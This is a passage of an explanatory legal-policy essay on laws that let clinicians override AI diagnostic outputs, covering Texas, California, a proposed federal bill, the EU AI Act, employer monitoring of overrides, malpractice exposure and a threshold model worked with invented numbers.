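Several other states have passed laws on who makes clinical decisions, though many concern insurance or therapy more than diagnosis. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) describes laws that bar health plans from using AI to make these decisions unless a clinician is involved, and others that preserve health care providers' independent judgement over their patients' care. Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont require a qualified professional to provide psychotherapy, while Utah permits mental health chatbots that disclose they are AI.

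Texas Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, deals directly with diagnosis. It lets practitioners use AI to help diagnose patients if they stay within their licence, review the records the AI creates and tell patients that they use AI. Because these duties fall on practitioners, they have a reason to check the AI's work, but the law doesn't protect them from employers who want them to check it faster.

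Medical boards also mostly regulate doctors. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, issued guidance in 2024 that holds physicians responsible for how they use AI's recommendations. A doctor could cite this guidance when she refuses to follow an output she thinks is wrong, but boards have limited power over a hospital that makes refusing difficult.

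### The fallen man's scan under these laws

In the opening example, the AI has marked a bleed that the radiologist does not see. The table applies three of the laws to rules her hospital might have. No court has interpreted any of them on this point, so the entries are interpretations of the text. The federal column assumes the bill passes unchanged.

| The hospital's rule | California's AB 1979 | Right to Override Act | EU AI Act |
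|---|---|---|---|
| Open the AI's output before signing | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write down why the mark is wrong | Allowed | Allowed, with limits on sharing the reason | Allowed |
| Wait for a second doctor to agree | Unclear | Probably banned | Probably allowed if the second doctor oversees the AI |
| Treat the man for a bleed unless a listed exception applies | Probably banned | Banned | Probably banned if nobody can depart from the list |
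| Let the software decide with no clinician reading | Probably banned | Probably banned | Depends on whether someone can still oversee and stop it |

The approval rule is the difficult one to assess. Under AB 1979, the hospital could argue that a licensed provider still makes the final decision, since the second doctor is also licensed. The radiologist could reply that she can no longer decide for herself. The federal bill is clearer because it gives the override to the clinician who judges it appropriate, and Markey complained about clinicians having to wait for someone else's consent. Under that bill, Kempt and Nagel's compulsory second opinion might be unlawful if the first doctor could not act until it arrived.

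A hospital could avoid most of this trouble by asking for the second opinion only after the radiologist has signed the report, as Virtual Radiologic does. She keeps her authority and the patient still gets a second look, but a real bleed might go untreated for longer than if the hospital had held the report for the second opinion.

### Time, monitoring and later blame

None of these laws sets a maximum workload or reserves time for disagreements. A hospital could obey them all and still leave the radiologist with 60 more scans to read before her shift ends. Disputing the mark means looking again, perhaps finding an old scan and writing a note. A court could decide that the "reasonable steps" in AB 1979 include enough staff for a radiologist to use her judgement, but the law doesn't mention staffing. Under the federal bill, a heavier schedule counts as retaliation only if her employer imposes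 it because of an override, so overworking everyone in the department equally doesn't count.

An employer could also keep counting a physician's overrides. The federal bill would restrict sharing the counts but not collecting them, and it doesn't define sharing, so it is unclear whether her own manager could see them. In Europe, the Act that lets people override an AI also requires hospitals to keep the AI's automatic logs. In California, a separate law, SB 947, will provide a partial safeguard from July 2027. According to Holland & Knight, employers will then need a person to corroborate an automated assessment with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review, before they use it to discipline someone. A score that ranked radiologists by how often they disagreed with the AI could not justify a dismissal by itself, but a supervisor who agreed with the score could provide the corroborating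 evidence.

If the man does have a bleed, her right to override won't protect her in court. The federal bill explicitly leaves malpractice and negligence claims open, and the Texas and California laws give her no immunity. The bill limits the sharing of override data, but not in malpractice cases, so the patient's lawyer could get the record that her manager might not be allowed to circulate. The same exception might help her if the data showed that most of the marks she had dismissed were false alarms.

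The threshold model gives an idea of how much a ban on retaliation could change. In the screening example, suppose that writing a note costs the radiologist 0.2 and the fear of discipline costs her 0.3, so that k is 0.5. Suppose also that she faces the same risk of a lost lawsuit as in the earlier example of an AI-flagged case. She then dismisses a flag when:

p < (F − k) / (F + M + qS) = 0.5 / 87.45, or about 0.57%

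A law that removed her fear of discipline would cut k to 0.2 and raise the threshold to about 0.91%. If she also had no note to write and no lawsuit to fear, the threshold would be 1.96%. On these invented numbers, even a perfectly enforced ban on retaliation would close only about a quarter of the gap. Shorter notes would close some of the rest, but most of what remains comes from malpractice law, which these bills do not change.
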